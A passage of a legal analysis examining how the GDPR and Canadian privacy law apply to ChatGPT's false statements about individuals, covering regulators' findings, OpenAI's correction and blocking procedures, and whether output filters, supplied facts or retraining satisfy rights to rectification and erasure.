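However, the wording of Article 5(1)(d) gives noyb more support than Barczentewicz allows. In its *Generative AI third call for evidence*, the UK regulator, the ICO, reads the article as two requirements: organisations must ensure that personal data is accurate, and they must "also" take every reasonable step to erase or rectify data that is not. Only the second requirement mentions reasonableness. The ICO softens the first by tying it to purpose. In its examples, which Christakis discusses, a model that helps game designers with storylines may connect real people with fictional events, but a model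 that summarises customer complaints has to be accurate. ChatGPT can do both jobs, so the purpose has to come from what the user asks, and "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is a request for facts.

The form of the answer may also decide whether the GDPR applies. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement about someone is personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. ChatGPT presented Holmen's conviction as fact, with a place, a date and a prison sentence, so it should be personal data under their test too.

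More importantly, each of the three men told OpenAI about one particular false statement rather than complaining about errors in general. Gawronski concedes that accuracy "is not absolute" and that a company need not search systematically for mistakes, but he argues that it must respond when someone reports one. This seems the better reading of "every reasonable step". It also fits the search engine comparison, since Google must act once someone shows it a manifest error. A provider that wants the leniency the Court showed to search engines would have to accept the same duty.

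OpenAI could answer that it was unable to correct a single fact. Gawronski doubts this because OpenAI could already stop ChatGPT from generating a name. He proposes a module that would compare answers with a database of reported corrections. Christakis is more cautious but expects that filters might in future remove one false detail about a public figure and leave the rest. He thinks providers owe public figures every reasonable effort in the meantime.

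On this approach, the wrong birth date is the weakest of the three cases for a fine. Christakis warns against punishing a provider whose model wrongly guesses a celebrity's date of birth and harms nobody, and a regulator would probably agree. But it can order a correction without imposing a fine, and the lack of harm is no reason to leave a known error in place.

Holmen's case is much stronger on the facts than Schrems's. OpenAI could not have argued, as it did with Schrems, that a block would deprive the public of information about an important person. Barczentewicz lists training a model to decline questions about people who are not public figures as one of the standard practices, and this would have prevented the answer. Either OpenAI had not trained the version Holmen used in this way, or the training failed.

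However, the legal basis of Holmen's complaint is narrower than it needed to be because it leaves out Article 16, which has no reasonableness limit. Olejnik expressly relied on that article in his complaint about the title of a paper. If the DPC accepts that OpenAI took every reasonable step on accuracy, Holmen's complaint could fail while Olejnik's succeeds.

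## Canada's findings on accuracy, correction and deletion in ChatGPT

On 6 May 2026, four Canadian regulators published findings on ChatGPT under their own laws. Three found that OpenAI had failed to meet its accuracy duties with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the case began. All four found that it had not given people an adequate way to have their information corrected or deleted. Neither the Garante nor the DPC has ruled on the similar question of whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the accuracy principle.

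The case started with one person's complaint in April 2023 that OpenAI had used their information without consent. A month later, the federal privacy commissioner's office closed that complaint and opened a wider investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the investigators interviewed OpenAI employees, received long written submissions from the company's lawyers, and tested ChatGPT as ordinary users between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The report's account of how OpenAI handles requests therefore comes largely from the company itself.

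OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy law does not cover answers that users generate for personal or domestic purposes. If that were right, the law would not cover an answer about Ms A given to a patient who asked at home. The regulators replied that the exemption protects individuals, and that a company running a commercial service cannot rely on it. The GDPR's household exemption also covers only natural persons, so the argument would probably fail in Europe too.

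### Accurate enough for what

The federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) requires personal information to be "as accurate, complete, and up-to-date as is necessary" for its intended purposes. Alberta's law similarly requires a reasonable effort to make information accurate, to the extent reasonable for the organisation's purposes.

The other two provinces have narrower rules. In British Columbia, the duty applies only if the organisation is likely to use the information for a decision that affects the person, or to disclose it to another organisation. In Quebec, it applies only when someone uses the information to make a decision about the person.

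If a patient at home reads in ChatGPT that Ms A lost her licence, OpenAI has made no decision about her and has not disclosed the claim to another organisation, so British Columbia's accuracy rule would seem not to apply. If a clinic considering hiring her asks ChatGPT the same question, OpenAI has disclosed the claim to another organisation and the rule does apply. The British Columbia regulator limited its finding accordingly. Quebec's regulator saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make decisions about people and made no finding on accuracy, but it encouraged OpenAI to follow the joint recommendations.

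Under the federal test, how accurate personal information must be depends on the purpose it is used for. OpenAI described its purpose as developing models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word, which is close to the argument that a chatbot need only be plausible. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI let people do with ChatGPT. Its policies allowed customers to use ChatGPT to support decisions about jobs or finances if a human reviewed them, and any user could ask for someone's biography. People can use ChatGPT both to write a wedding speech and to assess a job application, which requires more accuracy.

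The regulators accepted that the law does not require complete accuracy. They concluded that users must be able to tell how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people are, so that they can judge whether the statements are accurate enough for their purpose.

This is a good answer to the plausible-text argument, because a company can hardly disown the uses it permits. But it turns a duty about Ms A's information into a duty to inform other people, and even with a published error rate, her patients would not know which claim is false.

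### What OpenAI had not measured or shown

OpenAI had published accuracy tests of GPT-4 in nine subjects, including history, mathematics and code. GPT-4 scored roughly 70 to 80 per cent, depending on the subject, and GPT-3.5 was on average 19 percentage points lower. The regulators inferred that between 20 and 50 per cent of answers were wrong. OpenAI objected that the tests were not designed to measure overall accuracy or the accuracy of statements about people. The objection is fair, but it left OpenAI without a figure for either.

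When the regulators asked for an accuracy assessment, OpenAI pointed to an outside study, which it had also cited to the Garante, that gave ChatGPT a hallucination rate of 3 per cent. The study tested how often chatbots add false details when they summarise a supplied document, not what they say when a user asks about a person. OpenAI then confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 said about people.

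The one exception, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada records in a footnote, is that OpenAI had run evaluations to address false criminal claims ChatGPT had made about certain individuals. The footnote gives no dates or results. If OpenAI ran these evaluations before Arve Hjalmar Holmen reported that ChatGPT had invented a murder conviction for him, it already knew of this type of error when it sent him a template reply.

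The investigators were not satisfied with ChatGPT's warning, which appeared in small grey type below the box where users type their questions rather than next to the answer. Some answers carried a caveat about the date of the model's last update, but often only the first answer in a conversation did. The advice to check facts was also hard to follow, because GPT-3.5 never cited its sources and GPT-4 did so only when it searched the web. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had worked on a particular research project, then confirmed the claim when the investigators asked about it.

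Web search had a cost as well. Asked the same questions, GPT-4 with search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it.

The regulators also criticised the use of social media and discussion forums, which are full of opinions about other people, to train a model that would answer factual questions. They added that false statements about public figures and "professionals such as physicians" can cause harm.

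### What happens to a request for correction

OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators a fuller account of the correction procedure that it had outlined to the Garante.

Ms A would write to OpenAI by email or through its privacy portal. OpenAI first checks that the information relates to her. It then uses what she has sent to test whether the model produces the statement, and asks for links to the conversations and enough detail to show that the statement is false. Next it assesses her case, including whether she is a public figure and whether other people share her name. If it accepts that the statement is wrong, it may try to fine-tune the model. If this is technically impossible, it puts her verified details, such as her name, on a blocklist. Filters then check users' questions and ChatGPT's answers for those details, and ChatGPT stops responding to questions about her.

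Testing whether the model makes the statement could easily miss a real error. If ChatGPT says in one answer out of twenty that Ms A lost her licence, an employee who asks five times has a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of never seeing the claim, and one who asks twenty times still has a 36 per cent chance. Ms A should ask the patient for a link to the conversation, which would show that ChatGPT made the claim.

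The regulators accepted that OpenAI could hardly guarantee that a known falsehood would never reappear, and that blocking might be "the only viable alternative to correction". They mainly criticised the first step, in which OpenAI tries to verify that the information relates to the person asking. If it cannot verify this, it neither corrects nor blocks the information. OpenAI said that it often has difficulty with verification, but gave the regulators no evidence of how often it succeeds.

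Telling people with the same name apart is hardest in the training data, where a forum post about "Dr A" could concern any of several dentists. OpenAI told the regulators that for such names it will say only whether the name appears in its training data. A "no" would suggest to Ms A that the model had invented the claim, but she would learn little from a "yes" if she has namesakes. Even so, this is more than the person in the Dutch complaint seems to have received, since the DPC's record of that case mentions only a search for an email address.

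An answer to a user is usually much easier to link to a particular person than training data is. If the patient asked about Ms A at her practice in her town, the answer is about her, whatever the training data contains. OpenAI's caution about the training data is therefore a weak reason for not correcting the answer.

### Why OpenAI says it cannot delete

Canadian privacy statutes give people no general right to deletion, but people can withdraw their consent, and organisations must not keep information longer than they need it. Quebec also lets people have outdated information deleted.

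OpenAI told the regulators that reversing a model's training to remove one person's information was not currently feasible. Each weight adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so the effect of a single web page mixes with the effects of all later training text, and no index records which text changed which weights. OpenAI therefore handles deletion requests by blocking the person's verified details in ChatGPT's answers and keeping them out of future training data, as it had told the Garante.

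OpenAI may refuse a request if the person is a public figure, which it judges by their presence on the internet and generally by whether they have a Wikipedia page. It is more likely to refuse when the information is part of the person's public image, such as something they have spoken about openly. The regulators said they did not have enough evidence to judge whether this process was effective or appropriate.

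OpenAI's explanation of why it cannot reverse a model's training does not rule out changing the finished model. OpenAI's own correction procedure is based on the assumption that fine-tuning sometimes works. Researchers have also tried to remove or replace particular facts through unlearning and model editing, with mixed results.

The regulators had recommended that OpenAI either untrain its models or demonstrate why it could not. By the time they published their findings, this was no longer urgent for the two models they had examined. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and had not built its current models on either of them.

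### The measures OpenAI added

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with Canadian law in most respects. It also told the regulators about several measures it had introduced during the investigation.

OpenAI's most ambitious measure is a tool that masks personal information in web pages, licensed texts and users' conversations before a model trains on them. OpenAI said the tool can tell private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. For a politician, it would mask a home address but leave an office address. After OpenAI fine-tuned the tool on a small part of a public benchmark, it found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information on that benchmark and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of other text. OpenAI also reported substantial agreement between the tool and human annotators on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts.

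These results are strong, but they come from OpenAI itself, and real web pages may be harder. Even at the reported rate, 10,000 to 20,000 of every million pieces of personal information would be missed.

Masking has the same drawback as OpenAI's earlier rule of training only on information that appears more than once. It could keep a blogger's rumour about Ms A out of the model, but it could also keep out her entry in the dental register. It also would not stop the model from making up statements, because these have no source to mask.

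A second measure applies when someone asks for a correction. If users later ask about that person, OpenAI can prompt the model to search the web and base its answer on current pages. OpenAI asserted that this effectively addresses the risk of inaccurate answers. For Ms A, a search that finds the dental register would be close to a real correction, and better than blocking her name. But the result depends on which pages the search finds, and the investigation did not cover what OpenAI's business customers build.

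OpenAI can now also block a single detail about a public figure while still letting ChatGPT give accurate information about the rest of that person's life. The regulators called this a positive development but described it only for public figures, so it is unclear whether Ms A could have the claim about her licence blocked without OpenAI blocking all information about her.

OpenAI had begun to publish tests of accuracy about people. Its models scored between 15.5 and 70 per cent on PersonQA, averaging 41 per cent, which the regulators considered relatively low. That reading is a little harsh, because the score includes only correct answers, so "I don't know" counts the same as an error. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5 looked much better. When it asked gpt-5-thinking for biographies of notable people, the hallucination rate was 3.7 per cent without web search and 1 per cent with it. The regulators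 thought this appeared to support OpenAI's claim of progress, but they did not test the newer models.

### What the regulators asked for and what they got

Under the recommendations on accuracy, OpenAI was to measure how accurate ChatGPT is about people and tell users the result, for example in a more conspicuous permanent notice. It was also to give a source for each piece of personal information or, if there was none, mark it as unsourced.

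OpenAI promised much less than this. It agreed to publish a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices, promote it in the Canadian media, and include a link to its help article "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?" None of its listed commitments requires a new accuracy notice in ChatGPT or a mark on unsourced claims about people. The federal regulator acknowledged that the commitments differed from its recommendations in many respects but considered that they sufficiently addressed the recommendations' aims.

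This is hard to accept on accuracy. The regulators had found that users could not judge ChatGPT's statements about people, partly because the warning was too easy to miss. A patient who looks up her dentist is even less likely to see a link in a blog post than that warning. The regulators also wrote that web search "does not fully address our concerns", since ChatGPT does not always use it.

OpenAI's other promises have deadlines. It had three months to explain its training sources more fully and to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train its models on their chats. It had six months to make data exports easier to read and to tell users how to challenge what the exports contain. It also had to test a safeguard under which its models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives, even if these appear on a web page. It must send the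 regulators a report every quarter until it has met all its commitments.

### One investigation, four results

The regulators shared their evidence but each applied its own statute:

| Regulator | Accuracy | Correction and deletion | Consent to training on web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| Alberta | Breach | Breach | Breach, unresolved |
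| British Columbia | Breach where answers fed into a decision about the person or went to another organisation | Breach | Breach, unresolved |
| Quebec | No finding | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, unresolved |

"Conditionally resolved" means the complaint was justified but the regulator is satisfied with what the company has done and promised to do. The federal regulator gave three main reasons for this finding: the masking tool would greatly reduce the personal information in training data, the public now knew more about how companies train AI, and OpenAI had retired the models it trained without these protections.

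For the same reasons, the federal regulator accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future training. Under PIPEDA, the regulator could weigh people's changed expectations and the reduced risk to them against the company's needs and freedom of expression.

Alberta and British Columbia could not do this, because their statutes specify when consent counts without being expressly given. Broadly, either the person must have voluntarily given the organisation the information for the purpose in question, or the organisation must have notified them and given them a reasonable chance to refuse. Neither had happened for the people whose information OpenAI took from websites. The two regulators concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" valid consent for that data. They welcomed the new measures and will help to monitor them, but masking tools and correction forms could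 not supply the missing consent. They left open whether OpenAI's later models comply.

Their disagreement with the federal regulator was therefore about the legal basis for training. It does not show whether they thought OpenAI's new correction procedure was adequate.

Quebec's regulator considered the problems with individual rights conditionally resolved, but added that it decides disputes over correction case by case, so a resident whose request OpenAI refuses could still bring a dispute to it. The regulator found that problems with OpenAI's consent and data retention practices were unresolved, and recommended that OpenAI stop training on users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt in.

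### Enforcement since May 2026

OpenAI received no fine. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations. To get a binding order, the commissioner must apply to the Federal Court within one year of publishing the findings, which means by May 2027 in the OpenAI case. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) announced that the office had applied for such an order against Google, a year after finding that the company should stop showing certain news articles in searches for a person's name. The three provincial regulators can issue orders themselves.

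No court challenge to the May findings has come to light as of early December 2026, and the three-month and six-month deadlines have both passed. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that, in another case, OpenAI had asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's regulator for documents about a mass shooting.

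OpenAI also argued that the regulators had no power over anything it did before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when it had no office or staff in Canada. The regulators rejected this because the company was already collecting Canadians' information. A recent ruling gives the regulators some indirect support. The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reported that Ontario's Court of Appeal had dismissed OpenAI's challenge to the province's jurisdiction over a lawsuit about training on news articles.

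### How far the findings carry over to the GDPR

PIPEDA and the GDPR both tie accuracy to purpose, so a European regulator could answer the plausible-text argument as Canada did, by looking at the uses that OpenAI permits. The lack of testing should matter even more in Europe, because the accountability principle requires the company to prove compliance.

The Canadian regulators treated a clear warning as one way to meet the accuracy duty, but the EDPB's ChatGPT Taskforce did not accept warnings as a substitute for accuracy. A better notice might therefore satisfy the regulators in Canada without curing a breach in Ireland.

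The statutes also differ on correction. PIPEDA lets people challenge their information and have it amended "as appropriate", which could allow blocking when correction is technically impossible. Article 16 GDPR has no such qualification. Gawronski had already argued in Olejnik's complaint that blocking a name does not correct anything. The Canadian findings do not settle that argument, because they apply a more flexible rule. The GDPR also gives people an express right to erasure.

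Article 11 of the GDPR gives OpenAI a partial defence. A company that can show it is unable to identify someone in its data need not correct or delete that person's data, unless the person supplies further information that makes identification possible. Ms A could supply her registration number, her practice address and the patient's conversation. OpenAI could not then refuse her request just because her name is common.

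The Alberta and British Columbia findings on consent have little direct bearing on Europe, where companies rely on legitimate interests instead. European regulators can also order corrections and impose fines, so they do not have to accept a company's promises alone.

The most useful part of Canada's findings for the complaints in Dublin may be OpenAI's statement that it can now block a single detail about a public figure. Max Schrems needed this when OpenAI told him that it could hide his date of birth only by blocking everything about him. The DPC can ask when this became possible and whether OpenAI has done it for him.

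## Blocking or overriding what a model says about a person

A provider can block a single detail about a public figure (as OpenAI does), block a person's name altogether, give the model the correct fact along with the question, or make it search the web before it answers. These remedies change only what goes into the model or what users see of its answers, not the model itself. They are quicker and cheaper than changing the model's weights, so Ms A would probably get one of them.

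### Where each remedy acts

Besides an output filter, a provider can run an input filter, which the ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024) defines as software that detects and amends users' questions.

A blocklist of names can filter questions, answers or both, and requires only the spelling of Ms A's name. Patients would learn nothing from the model, true or false, about her or anyone who shares her name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ask 200 questions a year about Ms A and 1,800 about nine other people with her name, and that the model makes the false claim in 5 per cent of its answers about her. The blocklist would withhold 2,000 answers to stop 10 that contain the false claim. It could still miss an answer that misspells her name or calls her "the dentist on Harbour Street".

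A block on one fact filters the model's answers, using details that identify the dentist Ms A, such as her town and practice, and a description of the false claim. Because a model can word the claim in many ways, a second model might read each draft answer and judge whether it accuses this dentist of losing her licence. If it caught nine in ten false answers, one in ten would still get through. Matching words alone would be cruder, since it would also block the true sentence "Ms A was never struck off". The provider would also have to review the block from time to time, because if the authority did strike Ms A off in 2028, the filter would hide a true fact that her patients need.

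An instruction acts before the model writes anything. The provider adds a note to the model's hidden instructions, such as "The dental register listed Ms A as registered on 3 December 2026." The provider needs the correct fact and some proof of it. Patients would then usually read the truth instead of getting no answer. However, the provider could hardly put every correction into every conversation, because 10,000 notes of 50 tokens each would add half a million tokens. Its software would have to look up the note when a question mentions Ms A. If a user instead asked for a list of local dentists who had lost their licences, the software would not look up the note, and the model could still include her. A badly worded note could also prompt the model to mention the accusation to people who had never heard of it.

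A forced web search also acts before the model writes. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can do this for people who have asked for a correction. The provider needs enough detail to find pages about the right Ms A, but it doesn't need to know the correct fact, because the model takes it from the pages. The answer can change when the register does, which isn't possible with a fixed note. But the search could find the blog post that started the rumour. For questions about licences, the provider could limit the search to the official register. Alternatively, Ms A could ask the provider to exclude the blog post, much as the managers in *TU and RE v Google* asked Google to remove links.

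### "David Mayer" and the other blocked names

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It wrote "I'm unable to produce a response" or reported an error, then ended the chat. Ars Technica attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. People on Reddit and other social media soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

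OpenAI confirmed the problem with "David Mayer" on 3 December and blamed a privacy tool, according to a TechCrunch story quoted by Mind Matters. OpenAI had lifted the block on that name by the time Ars Technica published its report, but the other five names still ended the chat.

At least two of the five men had publicly objected to what ChatGPT said about them. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name* reports that ChatGPT had falsely claimed that police arrested Hood, a mayor in Australia, for bribery. He threatened to sue for defamation. About a month later, in 2023, a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT broke off at his name, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, so OpenAI had been blocking names for a year and a half before most people noticed. Willison (2024) writes that Hood and OpenAI settled out of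 court.

Turley, an American law professor, had said that ChatGPT referred to sexual harassment accusations against him that did not seem to exist. According to The Independent, he had not sued OpenAI, so a block apparently did not require a lawsuit. Scorza sat on the board of the Garante, which had banned ChatGPT in 2023. Zittrain is a Harvard professor who has written about the right to be forgotten, and Faber is a television journalist. The TechCrunch story suggests that both may also have asked for restrictions, but the press coverage mentions no specific complaint by either.

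The block affected anyone who shared one of these names. A teacher who asked ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a pupil called David Faber would have lost the whole answer. It is unclear which David Mayer the tool was supposed to protect. The GDPR covers only living people, so blocking the name for the sake of the dead professor in the Deccan Herald headline would have burdened his living namesakes without protecting anyone's data. The filter reacted to the names in any context, so someone could probably have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a web page by adding one of them to it.

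The blocks also drew attention to the men they were presumably meant to protect. Within days, strangers compiled a list of likely complainants, and newspapers retold the false stories about bribery and harassment to explain it. A patient who saw a chatbot crash at Ms A's name might well suspect something worse than a lost licence. A sentence such as "I have no reliable information about this person" would reveal much less.

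The filter existed only in ChatGPT. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) got normal answers about all six names. This kind of block would therefore not have stopped the dental booking website from telling visitors that Ms A had lost her licence.

People can ask OpenAI to remove information through a form on its website. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* quotes OpenAI's warning that a request "does not guarantee" removal from ChatGPT's outputs, because OpenAI weighs it against interests such as public access to information. The Decoder also considers blocking prompts by name too cumbersome to work on a large scale.

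### Gemma and the limits of control over published weights

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so anyone can download and run them. In 2025 Google also offered Gemma in AI Studio, its website for developers, where someone asked it whether the US senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* reports that the model generated a false story of misconduct involving a state trooper, with supposed news links that were broken or unrelated.

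Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive and called the answer defamation. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported on 3 November that Google had taken Gemma out of AI Studio but kept it available to developers through an API. Google said it had not intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Blackburn was not satisfied and wrote again on 21 November, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

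The withdrawal closed one route to the model, but the copies people had already downloaded could still produce the same story. A filter would not have helped with those copies either, because it is separate software that whoever runs the weights can leave out. Shrishak (2025) makes this point in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the EDPB that does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's views. Shrishak finds output controls easy to get around, especially for users who have the weights, and cites a public tutorial on removing the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

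Google's statement about Gemma's purpose deserves some weight, since a tool for developers need not be as accurate as an encyclopaedia. But the ICO expects a developer that relies on such a purpose to prevent other uses, for example through contract terms or by analysing how customers use the model. Google applied such a control late when it took Gemma off a website where anyone could type in a question. For downloaded copies, it has little more than the licence to limit use, because it cannot analyse what people do with a model on their own computers.

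### The French regulator's procedure

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, has published the most detailed instructions for a company that receives a letter like Ms A's. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) starts from the EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally fail this test, so people's rights apply to the model as well as to the training data.

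The company should first tell Ms A whether it understands her request to be about the training data or the model, and then try to find her. If it has the training data, it can look for her there before testing whether the model has memorised anything. If not, it can work out what the model might have memorised from the kinds of text used to train it. The CNIL recommends that developers prepare a set of test prompts for this, and the company may ask Ms A for the prompts that produced the statement. If it cannot identify her by itself, it must tell her so, where possible, and let her send more information.

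At this stage the company should also check whether the statement came from the model. It may have come from a web search or from a database that another business connected to the chatbot. If it came from such a database, Ms A has to turn to that business instead. If the tests find no sign that the model memorised the information but cannot rule it out, the CNIL recommends telling her so.

Next, the company weighs the harm to Ms A against the difficulty and cost of a remedy. In the CNIL's first example, a politician wants to be removed from a model that correctly states their offices. The company can in principle refuse, because retraining costs so much. In the second, an insurance model reveals how much an insurer paid to settle someone's claim, and the company must in principle propose a solution. Ms A's case looks more like the second example, and the CNIL mentions false claims of wrongful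 or criminal conduct as a harm that can justify an objection.

The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy. The company corrects or deletes the data in its training set and retrains the model, and it may handle several requests together. If it cannot retrain within the GDPR's deadline for a reply, it can use a filter until the next training run.

This order of preference makes sense for something the model has memorised, such as a rumour from a blog. It works less well for a false claim that was not in the training data, because the company has no false record to delete and the retrained model could generate the claim again. The CNIL points out that an answer may result from correlations in other data. For such a claim, a filter or a correct fact supplied with the question may be the main remedy rather than a stopgap.

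Where retraining a model would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts output filters as a response to rectification requests, erasure requests and objections. The company must show that the filter is effective and robust, meaning that nobody can circumvent it. Taken literally, this test would rule out almost every filter, because determined users keep finding prompts that get around them. A regulator would more likely ask whether an ordinary user could still get the false statement, perhaps by rewording the question.

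The CNIL also prefers general rules to a list of people who have complained. For example, if a product doesn't need to name anyone, software can recognise names in its answers and replace them. A company that does need a list must keep it secure and check whether the filter's behaviour reveals who is on it. OpenAI's filter revealed names on its blocklist in 2024. ChatGPT could not replace every name, because users often ask about people. But a general rule against unsourced accusations would protect Ms A before she had heard of the problem.

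Finally, the correction has to reach the businesses that use the model. The developer should send them the updated version, encourage them to delete old copies and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only regularly updated versions. If the developer relies on a filter instead, it must give these businesses the means to run the filter themselves. This would deal with the dental booking website, as long as the developer knows the website is a customer. The CNIL warns that as the techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

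### Britain and Germany

In a consultation in April 2024, the ICO took the view that how accurate a model must be depends on its purpose. After reading the responses, it kept that view largely unchanged in *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*. AI developers had argued that the businesses and consumers who use a model decide its purpose and should therefore answer for its accuracy. A respondent from the financial sector objected that developers are still primarily accountable for the quality of the output. One law firm warned that if disclaimers were enough, developers might put less effort into accuracy. The ICO set no minimum level of accuracy, but asked developers, businesses and users to communicate clearly so that a model's accuracy suits its final use.

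The ICO was more critical of filters. Developers told it that retraining was impractical and that they should handle corrections and erasure in the application, mainly with output filters. Civil society groups replied that carefully written prompts can defeat such filters. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* concluded that filters "may not be sufficient" because the data stays in the model. If a model contains personal data, the company needs a way to carry out requests on the model itself. The ICO said the industry had sent it no clear and verifiable evidence of measures that work.

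A company can refuse erasure if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data. In a footnote in the same document, the ICO says a company cannot refuse rectification on that ground when the person has the necessary evidence of the error. Ms A's extract from the dental register should be enough.

The ICO published both positions in December 2024 in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), and neither is a statutory code. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner has had a legal duty since 12 May 2026 to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO (2026) included the code in its plans for 2026/27, but Arnold & Porter does not expect it to take effect until 2027 (*The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice*, 2026). It is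 not yet known whether the code will cover filters.

Germany's regulators, who issue joint guidance as the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), treat each right separately. The DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024) states that a filter is generally not erasure, because the data behind the blocked answer may still be available to the model, but that it can help protect the person. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025) goes further.

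According to this later guidance, the right to rectification covers false outputs as well as false training data. The company must prevent the false output, for example by filtering it inside the system and correcting it before the user sees it. To restrict data under Article 18, it can use filters that recognise and block the relevant questions and answers.

The DSK is much stricter about erasure. If the information was in the training data and also appeared in an output, companies should normally assume that the model contains it. They must then train a new model without the data, or retrain the existing one and prove that the data is gone. They may use filters in the meantime, but the DSK calls these "keine Löschung" (no erasure). In a separate resolution, the DSK asked lawmakers to consider specific rules for running models that have memorised personal data, which suggests that it does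 not find the existing law entirely adequate.

Many people who work with these systems prefer controlling the output to changing the model. The federal regulator, the BfDI, evaluated 30 responses to its 2025 consultation. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports that 76 per cent favoured handling people's requests through measures in the system around the model, while only 4 per cent considered unlearning usable. Respondents said that filters treat the symptoms but are currently the only practical option. More than half of the responses came from businesses and their associations, so the figures are better evidence of what companies are prepared to do than of what the law requires.

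### Whether a block rectifies or erases

The ratings below are for a service that the provider runs itself, and they assume that the weights contain the false claim about Ms A:

| Remedy | Accuracy principle | Rectification | Erasure | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on her name | Stops most false answers, but hides true ones too | No | No | Yes |
| Block on the one claim | Yes, if reliable | Doubtful | No | Yes |
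| Correct fact supplied with the question | Yes, if reliable | Yes, for the output | No | No |
| Forced web search | Depends on the pages found | Depends on the pages found | No | No |

A block comes closest to restriction, as Gawronski argued about the block on Lukasz Olejnik's name. But restriction under Article 18(1)(a) lasts only until the company has checked the data, and the company can check Ms A's registration in minutes, so a block might be a good first response to her letter but not a complete one.

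It is harder to say whether blocking the one claim also rectifies it. The company could argue that blocking the false sentence leaves no inaccurate output to correct. But Ms A asked it to correct the statement about her licence, and a patient who asks about the licence still gets no answer. The DSK's example involves both filtering and correcting, which favours giving the model the right fact. Shrishak's report defines rectification more strictly, as erasing the old data and then adding the new. Under that definition, even a fully correct answer would not be enough while the weights still contained the accusation.

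If the model made up the claim when a patient asked, the weights may contain no accusation to erase. The company could delete the saved conversations and any logs of them, and use a filter to stop the model from repeating the claim. That may be all Article 17 can achieve. But to run the filter, the company has to keep a record of Ms A's name and the accusation she wants erased, so it should protect that record well.

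The German digital industry association BVDW (2025) argues for filters on practical grounds. It says that language models contain no editable records about people, so a company cannot correct or delete anything inside them and can protect people effectively only by acting on specific outputs. The claim that nothing inside a model can be corrected or deleted goes too far, since retraining can remove data and researchers have changed individual facts in a model's weights. The argument for filters is stronger when it is based on the harm. Ms A lost patients because of what they read, and changing the weights would help her little if patients noticed no difference.

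Search engines provide a legal argument for the same side. When Google has to remove a link, it stops showing the page in searches for the person's name, but the page stays online and people can still find it with other search terms. EU law accepts this as a way to satisfy the right to erasure, and a provider could argue that a filter does the same for a chatbot. But Google is allowed to leave the page in its index partly because someone else wrote it and others may have good reason to read it, and nobody has a comparable interest in keeping a false sentence about Ms A available in a model.

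The main objection to filters is that they miss too much. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* calls them "inherently unreliable" because they cannot cover every possible use. A filter that works in English may fail in Polish, and a provider may forget to add it to its next model or to its API. The person concerned would not notice, because they don't see other people's conversations. Changing the model's weights has the advantage that the correction, if it works, applies wherever the model is used.

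On balance, supplying the correct fact seems to adequately answer Ms A's request for rectification if the provider runs the model itself, applies the correction for its business customers too, and keeps testing it. It is not adequate for weights that anyone can download. It also does not fully erase the claim if the weights contain it, so the provider would still have to remove the claim at the next training run or explain why doing so would be disproportionate.

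The testing need not be expensive. If the company asks the model about Ms A 300 times, in different wordings and languages, and never gets the false claim, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of answers to such questions contain the claim (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It could run the test automatically for every new model and give Ms A and the regulator the results.

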